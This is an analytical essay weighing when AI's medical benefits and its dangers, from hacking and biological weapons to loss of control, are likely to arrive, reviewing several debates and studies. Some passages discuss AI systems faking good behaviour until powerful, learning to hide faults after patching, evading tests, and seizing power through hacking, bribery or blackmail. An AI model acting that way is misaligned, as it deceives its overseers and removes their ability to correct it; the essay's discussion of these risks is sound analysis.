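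AI can't simply take over this work, because defenders are less free to use it than attackers are. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, made this point in September, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). A criminal loses very little if their AI crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital that lets an AI change its systems could lose its patient records. According to POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), AI takes 15 minutes to exploit a flaw and an electricity company takes months to recover. The article probably exaggerates the difference, because it comes from Siemens Energy, a supplier to the industry, and compares the start of an attack with the end of a clean-up.

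Cyberattacks have so far been slower to arrive than officials expected. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said of AI's effect on hacking that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Five months later experts had seen many more patches but no matching rise in attacks. Perhaps software companies got the best models early enough to fix many flaws first, or perhaps criminals do well enough with stolen passwords.

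Officials don't expect the lull to last. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (by November 2028), and the date makes this forecast unusually easy to check. Software patches have therefore come first, a rise in attacks seems likely to follow within a few years, and most cures that depend on today's AI will come after both.

### A laboratory full of beginners

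Biological attacks are slower than hacking because somebody has to do physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners do that work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half were randomly assigned to use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

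The participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks used a harmless virus to model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and there was no clear difference on any individual task.

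This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially.

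The trial is better evidence that the physical work is hard. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, yet 144 of the 153 participants failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because people learn to handle equipment by watching someone use it. Real attackers would also have to obtain a laboratory and materials without anyone noticing. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, and its biological attacks still failed.

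The models in the trial are now old. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived part-way through. In hacking, the models released since then have gone from failing on weak networks to beating hardened ones. AI's abilities in biology may not have improved as fast, but a trial from 2025 can't show that. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and note that newer biology tools make fewer errors.

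Developers have become more worried since. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of two thresholds, which covers help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers new kinds. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

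These judgements don't contradict the trial. Anthropic adds safeguards when it can't rule out a danger, which requires much less evidence than showing the danger is real. And the trial measured how much AI helps an average beginner, while much of the danger comes from a few people who are more skilled and determined.

### Which comes first

Suppose in January 2030 a company builds one system that can design excellent drugs, break into hardened networks and guide a beginner through dangerous laboratory work. Attacks on networks could start that month if someone steals or misuses the system, and perhaps a year later if attackers have to wait for a copy. Going by the FDA's usual figures, its drugs would reach pharmacies between mid-2032 and mid-2037. A pill that prevents Alzheimer's would take longer, unless regulators accepted a surrogate endpoint.

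Software attacks are fairly certain to come before new drugs, because an attack skips nearly every step that slows a drug down. The order is less certain for biological attacks. They will probably still become practical before a new drug is ready, but few people want to commit one, most who try will fail, and the first attack could come long after the first cures or never. Vaccines could also arrive much sooner than other medicines, as they did in 2020, though people would have to survive the months before they were ready.

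The lags are therefore mostly a reason to expect danger before cures, and they don't justify expecting cures by 2036 but danger only in the distant future. Laboratory work is an obstacle to biological weapons, and a speaker can fairly cite it as a reason to expect them later. But a drug company also has to do difficult laboratory work, and then run the trials.

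## "AI as Normal Technology": benefits and dangers both slow

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most of AI's dangers, like its benefits, have to pass through slow stages before anyone feels them, even though clinical trials delay cures and not cyberattacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the 15,000-word essay in April 2025, and it has become the best-known argument that AI's benefits and dangers are both far off.

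"AI as Normal Technology" calls AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and predicts that it will transform the economy over decades. The paper also argues that people can keep control of AI during that time without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

### From invention to wider change

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four stages and find something that slows each one. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, which share the essay's title.

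| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and computing power is expensive |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Products must be reliable, and real mistakes are a costly way to learn |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Habits and ways of working change slowly |
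| Diffusion | Use spreads and society reorganises around it | Extreme personalisation | Firms, laws and professions have to change |

"AI as Normal Technology" puts the least weight on invention, arguing that the later stages would still take a long time even if AI's methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn a method into a product. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any person after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because a company can't let its cars crash millions of times to learn.

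Organisations are also slow to adopt AI where mistakes matter. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of this software used decades-old statistical methods. A more complicated tool from the software company Epic, designed to predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to use a doctor's prescription of antibiotics as a clue, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection.

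The last stage can take the longest. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity's benefits still hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. To benefit more, they had to redesign the building around a production line, then hire and train workers differently.

### One delay for both sides

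Under the consistency rule, a hazard becomes possible once the capability behind it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor add the condition that somebody has to use the system, because they think both benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI. An AI that could run a hospital can't save or kill patients until a hospital installs it. Someone who holds this view can consistently expect both the benefits and the risks to be far off.

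The argument works best for accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless companies to lose customers or licences, citing self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, whereas Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that this didn't happen with social media, where harms are much harder to trace to a product. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

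In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can build a useful AI model that criminals can't misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the fraud later, with email filters and secure browsers. For biological weapons, they would restrict dangerous materials and equipment.

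Narayanan and Kapoor also apply their argument about slow adoption to loss of control. Organisations try a new system on unimportant jobs before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them from a shop, its owner will switch it off long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. A cleverer system might pretend to be well behaved until it had enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AIs to catch it lying.

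"AI as Normal Technology" calls a catastrophic loss of control "speculative", meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero. Astronomers faced a similar uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the matter, but astronomers knew which ones to take and had seven years to take them. Nobody has a similar procedure for showing that an AI system will stay under control once it is more capable than its testers.

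### Who doesn't have to wait

The average organisation adopts AI slowly, but some dangers depend on the fastest adopters. Suppose that 1% of the people who could use a new system learn to use it well in its first year. If these people run hospitals, nearly all patients will notice no difference. But among 1,000 criminals, ten would be able to use the system to commit crimes.

AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, made this objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked mostly at the most cautious. A hospital had to hold long meetings before it bought sepsis software, but its doctors could open ChatGPT on their own. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

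Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that AI is spreading unusually fast. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that adoption figures often include dull tasks like typing up dictated notes. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. They also noted that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day.

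The dispute about doctors matters less than it seems, because the AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company has expert staff and no regulator to satisfy, so it can use a new model on the day it finishes training it. Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to analyse armed forces.

### Resilience

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted half of the thesis. He agreed that AI's effects on jobs had been slow, but thought its dangers in hacking and biology could justify extraordinary government restrictions.

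Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that an attacker needn't go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They said their argument about misuse had always depended on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They had already written in *AI as Normal Technology* that their economic and safety arguments were "largely different", and that a person could accept one without the other.

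This weakens the claim that the benefits and dangers will all be delayed together. Slow adoption postpones the benefits and the accidents, but only good defences can postpone an attack. Anyone who accepts the essay's economic argument but doubts that the defences will work should expect some dangers well before most of the benefits.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe good defences as resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their best example is software that searches for flaws in other software. For years, such tools have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained more than attackers, partly because defenders had fuller access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that not every such change went smoothly. When the first internet worms spread, attackers had a large advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds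 took down major shopping sites.

They prefer this approach to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions would therefore gain little time, and enforcing them would give governments more and more power over research. They want governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA and to help schools, hospitals and power grids find their own weaknesses.

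Defences have to spread through the same slow institutions as AI itself. If a hospital takes a decade to adopt a useful diagnostic tool, it probably won't adopt better security in six months. Narayanan and Kapoor partly admit this, calling the US government's record on resilience underwhelming and blaming decades of accumulated procedure. But that makes the few months of delay that restrictions could provide more valuable than they acknowledge, because a slow hospital could use the time to patch its computers.

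### AI that improves AI

Recursive self-improvement is a harder case because the developer is also the user. The AI Futures Project thinks it will begin within two to ten years and produce systems that can overcome every other obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI would take over AI research gradually, with no sudden jump. The group agreed, but pointed out that continuous change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

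Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology that a system can't remove limits in the outside world by improving its own design. A better model would still need permission to act and real experience to become reliable. They added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) describes AI becoming central to AI research while friction cancels much of the gain at each step. Progress would then be closer to linear than explosive, though the author still expects changes large enough to destabilise society within a few years.

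### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed in that case.

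Their disagreement is therefore mostly about one date. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027*, first gave medians for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. Seven months later they changed these to 2030, 2033 and 2035, which they probably would not have done if they had only wanted to predict an early catastrophe. A year after that they moved their forecasts sharply earlier again, and in November 2026 they wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

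Within a decade or so, they expect both the danger and the benefits, including superintelligence and tiny factories that build things atom by atom. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Each side puts benefits and dangers on the same schedule, but the two schedules are about half a century apart.

Both sides thought the world would probably look much the same in early 2029, and that an AI might still fail to book a flight to Paris. They also expected AI to still be unable to discover new science on its own. In mathematics, at least, they were wrong within a year. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that a Claude model, with no human input, had found the core of an algorithm that refuted a central conjecture in computer science.

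The Asterisk statement includes agreement that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions, often in ways that tests don't detect. This is awkward for the original essay from April, in which Narayanan and Kapoor relied on a badly behaved system failing its early tests. They can answer that people should limit any system's power whether or not it passes, which the statement also advises. But a company that follows this advice will have to give up some of AI's benefits, and its rivals may not do the same.

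### The evidence of 2026

The economic figures for 2026 look normal. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) reports that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range of growth over the past two years. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Much of this increase comes from spending on AI rather than using it. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

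Narayanan and Kapoor expected a quiet economy in 2026, but so did their opponents, who also think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. The quiet economy therefore can't show which of them is right.

AI's abilities have grown much faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3%, more than 16 times as high.

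This test is harder to dismiss than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor criticised in 2025. They pointed out that GPT-4's high marks on the bar exam revealed little about whether it could practise law, because exams reward memory, whereas the Remote Labor Index uses actual work. Even so, a client who handed over 100 projects would get about 41 acceptable results and would have to work out which ones they were. That checking is one reason a big rise in ability can have a small effect on the economy.

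"AI as Normal Technology" also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction still holds, but only narrowly. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie in a contest on a wider range of questions. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points a question.

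The most useful evidence comes from inside the AI companies, where adoption has been fast. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports from a securities filing that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Yet the METR estimate that led to a shorter *AI 2027* forecast put Anthropic's progress at only about twice its historical rate. Writing code was evidently not the main constraint on research. That fits the idea of friction, although a doubling is still a large change.

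AI at Google DeepMind looks more like a normal technology. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code without significantly speeding up its AI progress, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But the following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

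None of this has changed Narayanan's mind. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan said the framework would hold unless something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern, and that he wasn't very worried about that. He was still defending the framework in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

His position would be easier to test if it included probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their slow future as the median outcome and decline to give probabilities for the alternatives. But a median leaves about half the probability for faster outcomes, so someone could accept their median and still think there is a serious chance of strong AGI by 2035.

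A critic on the forum LessWrong suggested in *AI is not normal technology* (2026) that "AI as Normal Technology" is popular mainly because people, including the critic, would like it to be true. That may explain why some readers accept the essay. It is a less convincing explanation of why the authors hold their view, because they expect neither early cures nor early catastrophe, and someone choosing timelines for comfort would presumably still expect the early cures.

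### "Not very close"

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the danger for a different reason. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects will be slow even if the technology advances quickly. The Brookings article focuses on the technology itself, mainly claiming that AI companies are "not very close" to a system that could threaten humanity.

One reason was that making models larger had stopped producing big improvements, and OpenAI's latest release was only modestly better than the one before. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Another reason was that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Policymakers therefore had plenty of time, and should spend most of it on more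 urgent harms.

The article gives no date for AI's benefits. It says superintelligent tools could do a great deal to help people flourish, but it places superintelligence in the remote future, so those benefits would be remote too. On that reading, its timelines for benefits and dangers match. It doesn't indicate when to expect benefits that need less than superintelligence, such as a better cancer drug, and it would be unfair to guess. Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor and says donations don't influence its findings. In any case, a company spending heavily on general intelligence would gain little from a claim that it is far away.

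The claim about research has held up worst. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and an outsider's estimate might be lower. But only a very large error would put Claude at the level of the glitchy agents of 2025.

The claim that there was "plenty of time" was doubtful even in 2025. Brookings quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun saying that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades", and calls giving such a system safe goals a major unsolved problem. As with Russell's asteroid, whether that is plenty of time depends on how long the problem takes to solve.

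## Danger soon, cures late or never: the reverse pattern

Arguing for stopping AI, or slowing it down a lot, is easier if the danger is close and the cures are far away. Some people who want AI companies to stop assume this timing, and the long lags in medicine partly justify it. But the consistency rule applies to them as well, so anyone who expects only the harm has to explain what would delay or prevent the benefit.

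### One machine, and the deaths come first

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, and Nate Soares is its president. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an answer on the book's website, Yudkowsky discusses the cures people would give up by not building superintelligence.

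He concedes that superintelligence could find cures for cancer, heart disease and the diseases of ageing far faster than people will on their own. Delay would therefore mean more deaths, he writes, except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people". Making such a machine care about the right things is a separate problem, and solving it takes time that companies don't have in a race. If they rush, nobody gets the cures, but people could still have them later if companies wait until they have solved that problem.

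This argument depends on only one date, the arrival of superintelligence, because the cures and the deaths would come from the same machine. Patients killed by it couldn't benefit from its cures, so the catastrophe would cancel the benefit whether or not biology is slow. Yudkowsky doesn't give a year for superintelligence in this answer, so "danger soon" isn't quite his position; he expects the danger whenever superintelligence arrives.

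The argument therefore depends on how likely the machine is to kill people. Suppose a patient will otherwise die and the machine arrives in time to help. If it has a 95% chance of killing everyone, it offers the patient at most a 5% chance of a cure, and ordinary medicine may well do better. If it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, it could offer up to a 90% chance of a cure. Yudkowsky tells sick people that they very likely have a better chance if humanity backs off, which is plausible with the first figure and doubtful with the second. With either figure, he is right that nobody has asked the patients or their families whether they want to risk the families' lives for a cure.

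Yudkowsky suggests other ways to help the sick, including gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI tools that speed up research. He also recommends brain preservation, which means storing a dead person's brain until medicine can revive them. Nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain. Yudkowsky thinks an AI capable of offering immortality could "almost surely" do it, but the patient would then have to wait for someone to build much the same AI safely, and nobody knows when that will happen. He gives no dates for the other treatments either, so a 60-year-old with cancer can't tell from his answer how much a halt would harm them.

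An AI system might be useful in laboratories for several years before it was strong enough to defeat anybody, and one with hostile aims would have a reason to be helpful while it was still weak. Some cures could arrive in those years. Yudkowsky's answer doesn't address this possibility, but his institute has discussed it elsewhere.

### A medical AI that knows nothing about people

MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* begins with a hypothetical in which governments have banned advanced AI everywhere except at one international centre, which has unlimited time and must stop at the first warning sign. MIRI advises shutting that centre down too, but its researchers also explain how they would try to get cures from it if forced to.

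The researchers would start with an AI too weak to threaten anyone. It would read medical papers and translate the facts into a special language, leaving out everything about their authors and the wider world. The researchers would then train a second AI on those facts alone. It would know a great deal about tumours, but it wouldn't have learned about human psychology, computer programming or the existence of people who might switch it off.

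The idea depends on a guess that learning some subjects makes an AI dangerous sooner than learning others. MIRI's list of the more dangerous subjects includes programming, AI research, predicting individual people and game theory (the mathematics of conflict and cooperation). Current language models learn all of these together. MIRI thinks a purely medical AI might produce cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before it showed the kind of warning signs that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was already showing in 2024.

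That would put the cures before the danger, a surprising concession from this institute. Which capability arrives first would then depend partly on what developers choose to teach. But the separation wouldn't last, because general intelligence helps solve some medical problems. A system that kept getting better at medicine would eventually work out that there was a larger world and start reasoning about it, so the same capability would produce both the benefit and the hazard.

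MIRI still prefers a shutdown mainly because it doubts that such a project would be run well, and biology has little to do with it. Its researchers say they would trust at most about ten people to run one. They think AI companies respond to a warning sign by trying patches until the sign disappears, which may only teach the system to hide the fault. They admit that calling the project impossible would be simpler. An organisation that only wanted arguments for a halt would presumably have done that, so the admission is some evidence that MIRI is reporting its actual view.

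The plan is speculative. Nobody has shown that an AI trained on stripped-down medical facts could find a cure for anything, and the list of dangerous subjects comes from judgement rather than experiment. The plan also conflicts somewhat with Yudkowsky's advice to speed up medicine with narrow AI. He can avoid the conflict by saying that he means tools like AlphaFold, while the note is about systems at or above human level. But if only such tools are safe enough to use, medical progress will probably be modest.

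### "We can't compress time"

A different group doubts that superintelligence would bring the cures even if it were safe. Tristan Harris interviewed one of them, Emilia Javorsky, on the podcast of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit he co-founded that criticises the technology industry. Javorsky is a physician who directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. She is enthusiastic about AI in medicine and expects it to help cancer research make a lot of progress in the next decade, but she rejects the promise that one giant general model will find the cure.

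Her argument starts with cases where AI already works. It reads mammograms well because radiologists have labelled a huge number of them. AlphaFold worked because scientists around the world had spent decades adding known protein structures to a shared database. Cancer researchers have no comparable data. They lack even a national collection of cancer genetics and scans that they can easily use together, and nobody has a record of what happens inside each patient over the ten years a tumour takes to develop.

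Javorsky says AI also can't make up for the missing data by reasoning from basic rules, because biology lacks the kind of rules that mathematics and physics have. She accepts that AI is advancing quickly in those two fields. Over 90% of the treatments that work in mice fail in people, so researchers have to test them on people, and a cancer trial often has to follow its patients for five or six years. AI can't supply more patients for these trials, even though it can supply more molecules to test. An effective drug can also fail for financial reasons. Companies have abandoned promising new antibiotics because doctors save them for emergencies, so the drugs never earn enough.

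The claims about trials are the strongest part of her argument, and they fit the record of AI-designed drugs so far. Her evidence that intelligence isn't the bottleneck is weaker. She cites estimates that medical knowledge used to double every 50 years and now doubles every 73 days, while the number of new treatments has stayed flat. But anything that doubles every 73 days grows 32-fold in a year. That can only be a count of papers and data, and more papers don't necessarily mean more insight. Amodei could accept the same figures and argue that they support him, because he thinks a small number of exceptional scientists make most of the discoveries that matter.

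Javorsky also says that covering the Earth in computer chips wouldn't be enough to simulate a minute of a person's biology. That may be so, but AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from examples, without simulating the folding atom by atom. When she says that medicine has never cured a complex chronic disease, she overlooks some cancers. Doctors now cure most cases of testicular cancer, including many that have spread.

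She would rather spend the money on data and specialised tools. She puts spending on superintelligence and its infrastructure at more than $540 billion in 2026, about 75 times the $7.2 billion budget of America's National Cancer Institute. The comparison is a little unfair, since much of the larger sum pays for ordinary AI products and comes from investors who might never have put it into cancer research. Her alternative would also be slow, since its model is UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years.

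### Would the danger have to wait too?

Javorsky's reasons apply to only some dangers. Software is much closer to mathematics than to medicine, so she could consistently expect dangerous hacking soon and cures for cancer much later.

But her reasons should also delay a newly designed plague. If nobody has the data to predict what a molecule will do in a human body, that should hinder weapon designers as well as drug designers. Designing a weapon is easier in some ways, because it needn't be safe and there are already deadly viruses to copy. Still, anyone who says biology will prevent a superintelligence from curing people should explain why designing a plague would be so much easier.

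The harder case is an AI that takes over the world. Human society is also a complicated system with no basic rules to reason from, and an AI planning to seize power would have no database of earlier successful attempts. Harris defines superintelligence as more capable than all of humanity combined, and at one point describes the companies as trying to "build a God", yet he also calls the machine a genie that won't deliver the cancer drugs. A listener could reasonably ask why more intelligence would do so much against governments if it does little against cancer.

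One possible reason to expect the danger earlier is that seizing power may be easier than curing cancer. Curing cancer means beating hundreds of different diseases without harming the patient, while someone trying to seize power needs only one method to work and can choose the easiest, such as hacking, bribery or blackmail. Breaking things is also usually easier than repairing them. But this argument depends on how easy it is to seize power, which a lack of cancer data doesn't establish.

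Some of Harris's worries don't depend on superintelligence. He thinks the promise of cures helps make a handful of people extremely rich and protects them from regulation. That could happen even if the AI proved disappointing.

### Gary Marcus and the unreliable machine

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and retired New York University professor, has a simpler reason for expecting harm first. He has argued for years that language models make things up and reason badly, and that AGI will need different ideas. In 2023 he nevertheless signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Some people found that odd because he thought the systems were overrated. That spring, he explained that a mediocre AI can do plenty of harm if enough people use it.

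He argues that today's systems are too unreliable to provide big benefits, such as an AI doctor or scientist, which require a machine that people can trust. Many harms don't require that, and some happen because the machine is wrong. A hospital couldn't use a system for anything if it worked only once in a thousand tries. But a swindler who sends a million AI-written messages with that success rate has 1,000 victims, and the failed messages don't matter to him.

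So the benefit and the harm need different levels of reliability, and Marcus can reasonably give them different dates. But the argument doesn't cover harms that also require reliability, such as a long attack on a computer network. If an AI gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete a 32-step attack only about one time in five. Greater reliability would bring both the benefits and this kind of danger closer.

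Marcus's position also looks less lopsided when harms are compared with benefits of similar size. He expects fairly small harms now from existing systems, which also bring fairly small benefits, such as help with writing and code, as long as somebody checks the output. The cures he considers distant would require far more capable AI, as would most human extinction scenarios.

He has been willing to make his long timeline testable. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI wouldn't exist by the end of 2029, and proposed five tests, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check. Now that AI is making discoveries in mathematics, it looks much more likely to pass the proof test in time than it did then, though the cooking test may take longer.

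### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on the first and largest stage of training language models, announced that he had left Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the number of views at 169 million, 28 times as many as for an earlier, well-known resignation from OpenAI.

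Coxon gave no percentage in the thread. The figure people often attribute to him, a more than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade, came from a reply by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as adding that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Three days after resigning, Coxon gave his own estimate, a 10% chance of human extinction in ten years if AI companies didn't get things in check, according to TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026).

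| Speaker | Claim about human extinction | Period ends |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon, in his thread | The people building AI believe it could happen | End of the decade |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | September 2036 |
| Coxon, on television | 10%, if companies don't get things in check | September 2036 |

News reports blurred these dates. paddo summarised Hubinger's figure as extinction "this decade", which makes the deadline about six years earlier. TMZ said Coxon had revealed "how much time we have left", as if a one-in-ten chance were a fixed deadline. If the 10% is spread evenly over the ten years, the chance of extinction before the end of 2030 is a little over 4%. That is still horrifying, but it is far from a prediction that everyone will be dead by then. Jensen Huang was replying to warnings like these when he gave a "0% chance" for 2030.

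Coxon didn't mention cures in his thread. The nearest he came was a sentence predicting superhuman systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". Medicine is a field, so on a plain reading he expects the ability to transform it at the same time as the ability to do great harm. That makes him a poor example of the reverse pattern. He talks about one side and leaves the other out, but the dates that his words imply are the same. ("Overnight" can't be right for medicines that need trials, though it might be for the research.)

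His omission still matters because he suggests that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He calls this costly but doesn't say what would be lost. For someone who thinks AI will soon revolutionise every field, delayed cures would have to be a large part of that loss.

Coxon's main evidence is what the people around him believe. Their beliefs are some evidence, since they know the systems well, and paddo reports that Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Amodei also believes that AI will make cancer a thing of the past within a decade. If Coxon's readers accept insiders' beliefs as good evidence for the danger, they should accept them as good evidence for the cures too.

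The science writer Philip Ball would reject both. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complained that journalists had hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and had assumed that the people making the technology know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has trained the public to react this way by presenting its products as the work of geniuses. He says the real counter-argument is about the framing, not the probabilities, but a story that flatters the industry could still be true.

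### Who gains from an early danger?

Coxon's critics also questioned his motives. Scott Galloway, a business professor and podcaster, accused him of catastrophising and "techno-narcissism", which Coxon told TMZ was fair to raise. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentions the common suspicion that AI companies talk up the threat to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon is unlikely to have had that motive, since he was leaving the industry and calling for a ban on its products.

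Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, offered a more detailed theory in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argued that Coxon was worried about AI long before he worked on it. By his account, Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme funded by the Good Ventures foundation, a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and takes AI risk seriously. Goertzel concluded that Coxon joined the companies to change them from inside and then timed his exit for the greatest effect. Part of this is second-hand, and Goertzel admitted he couldn't confirm the exact sum from public records.

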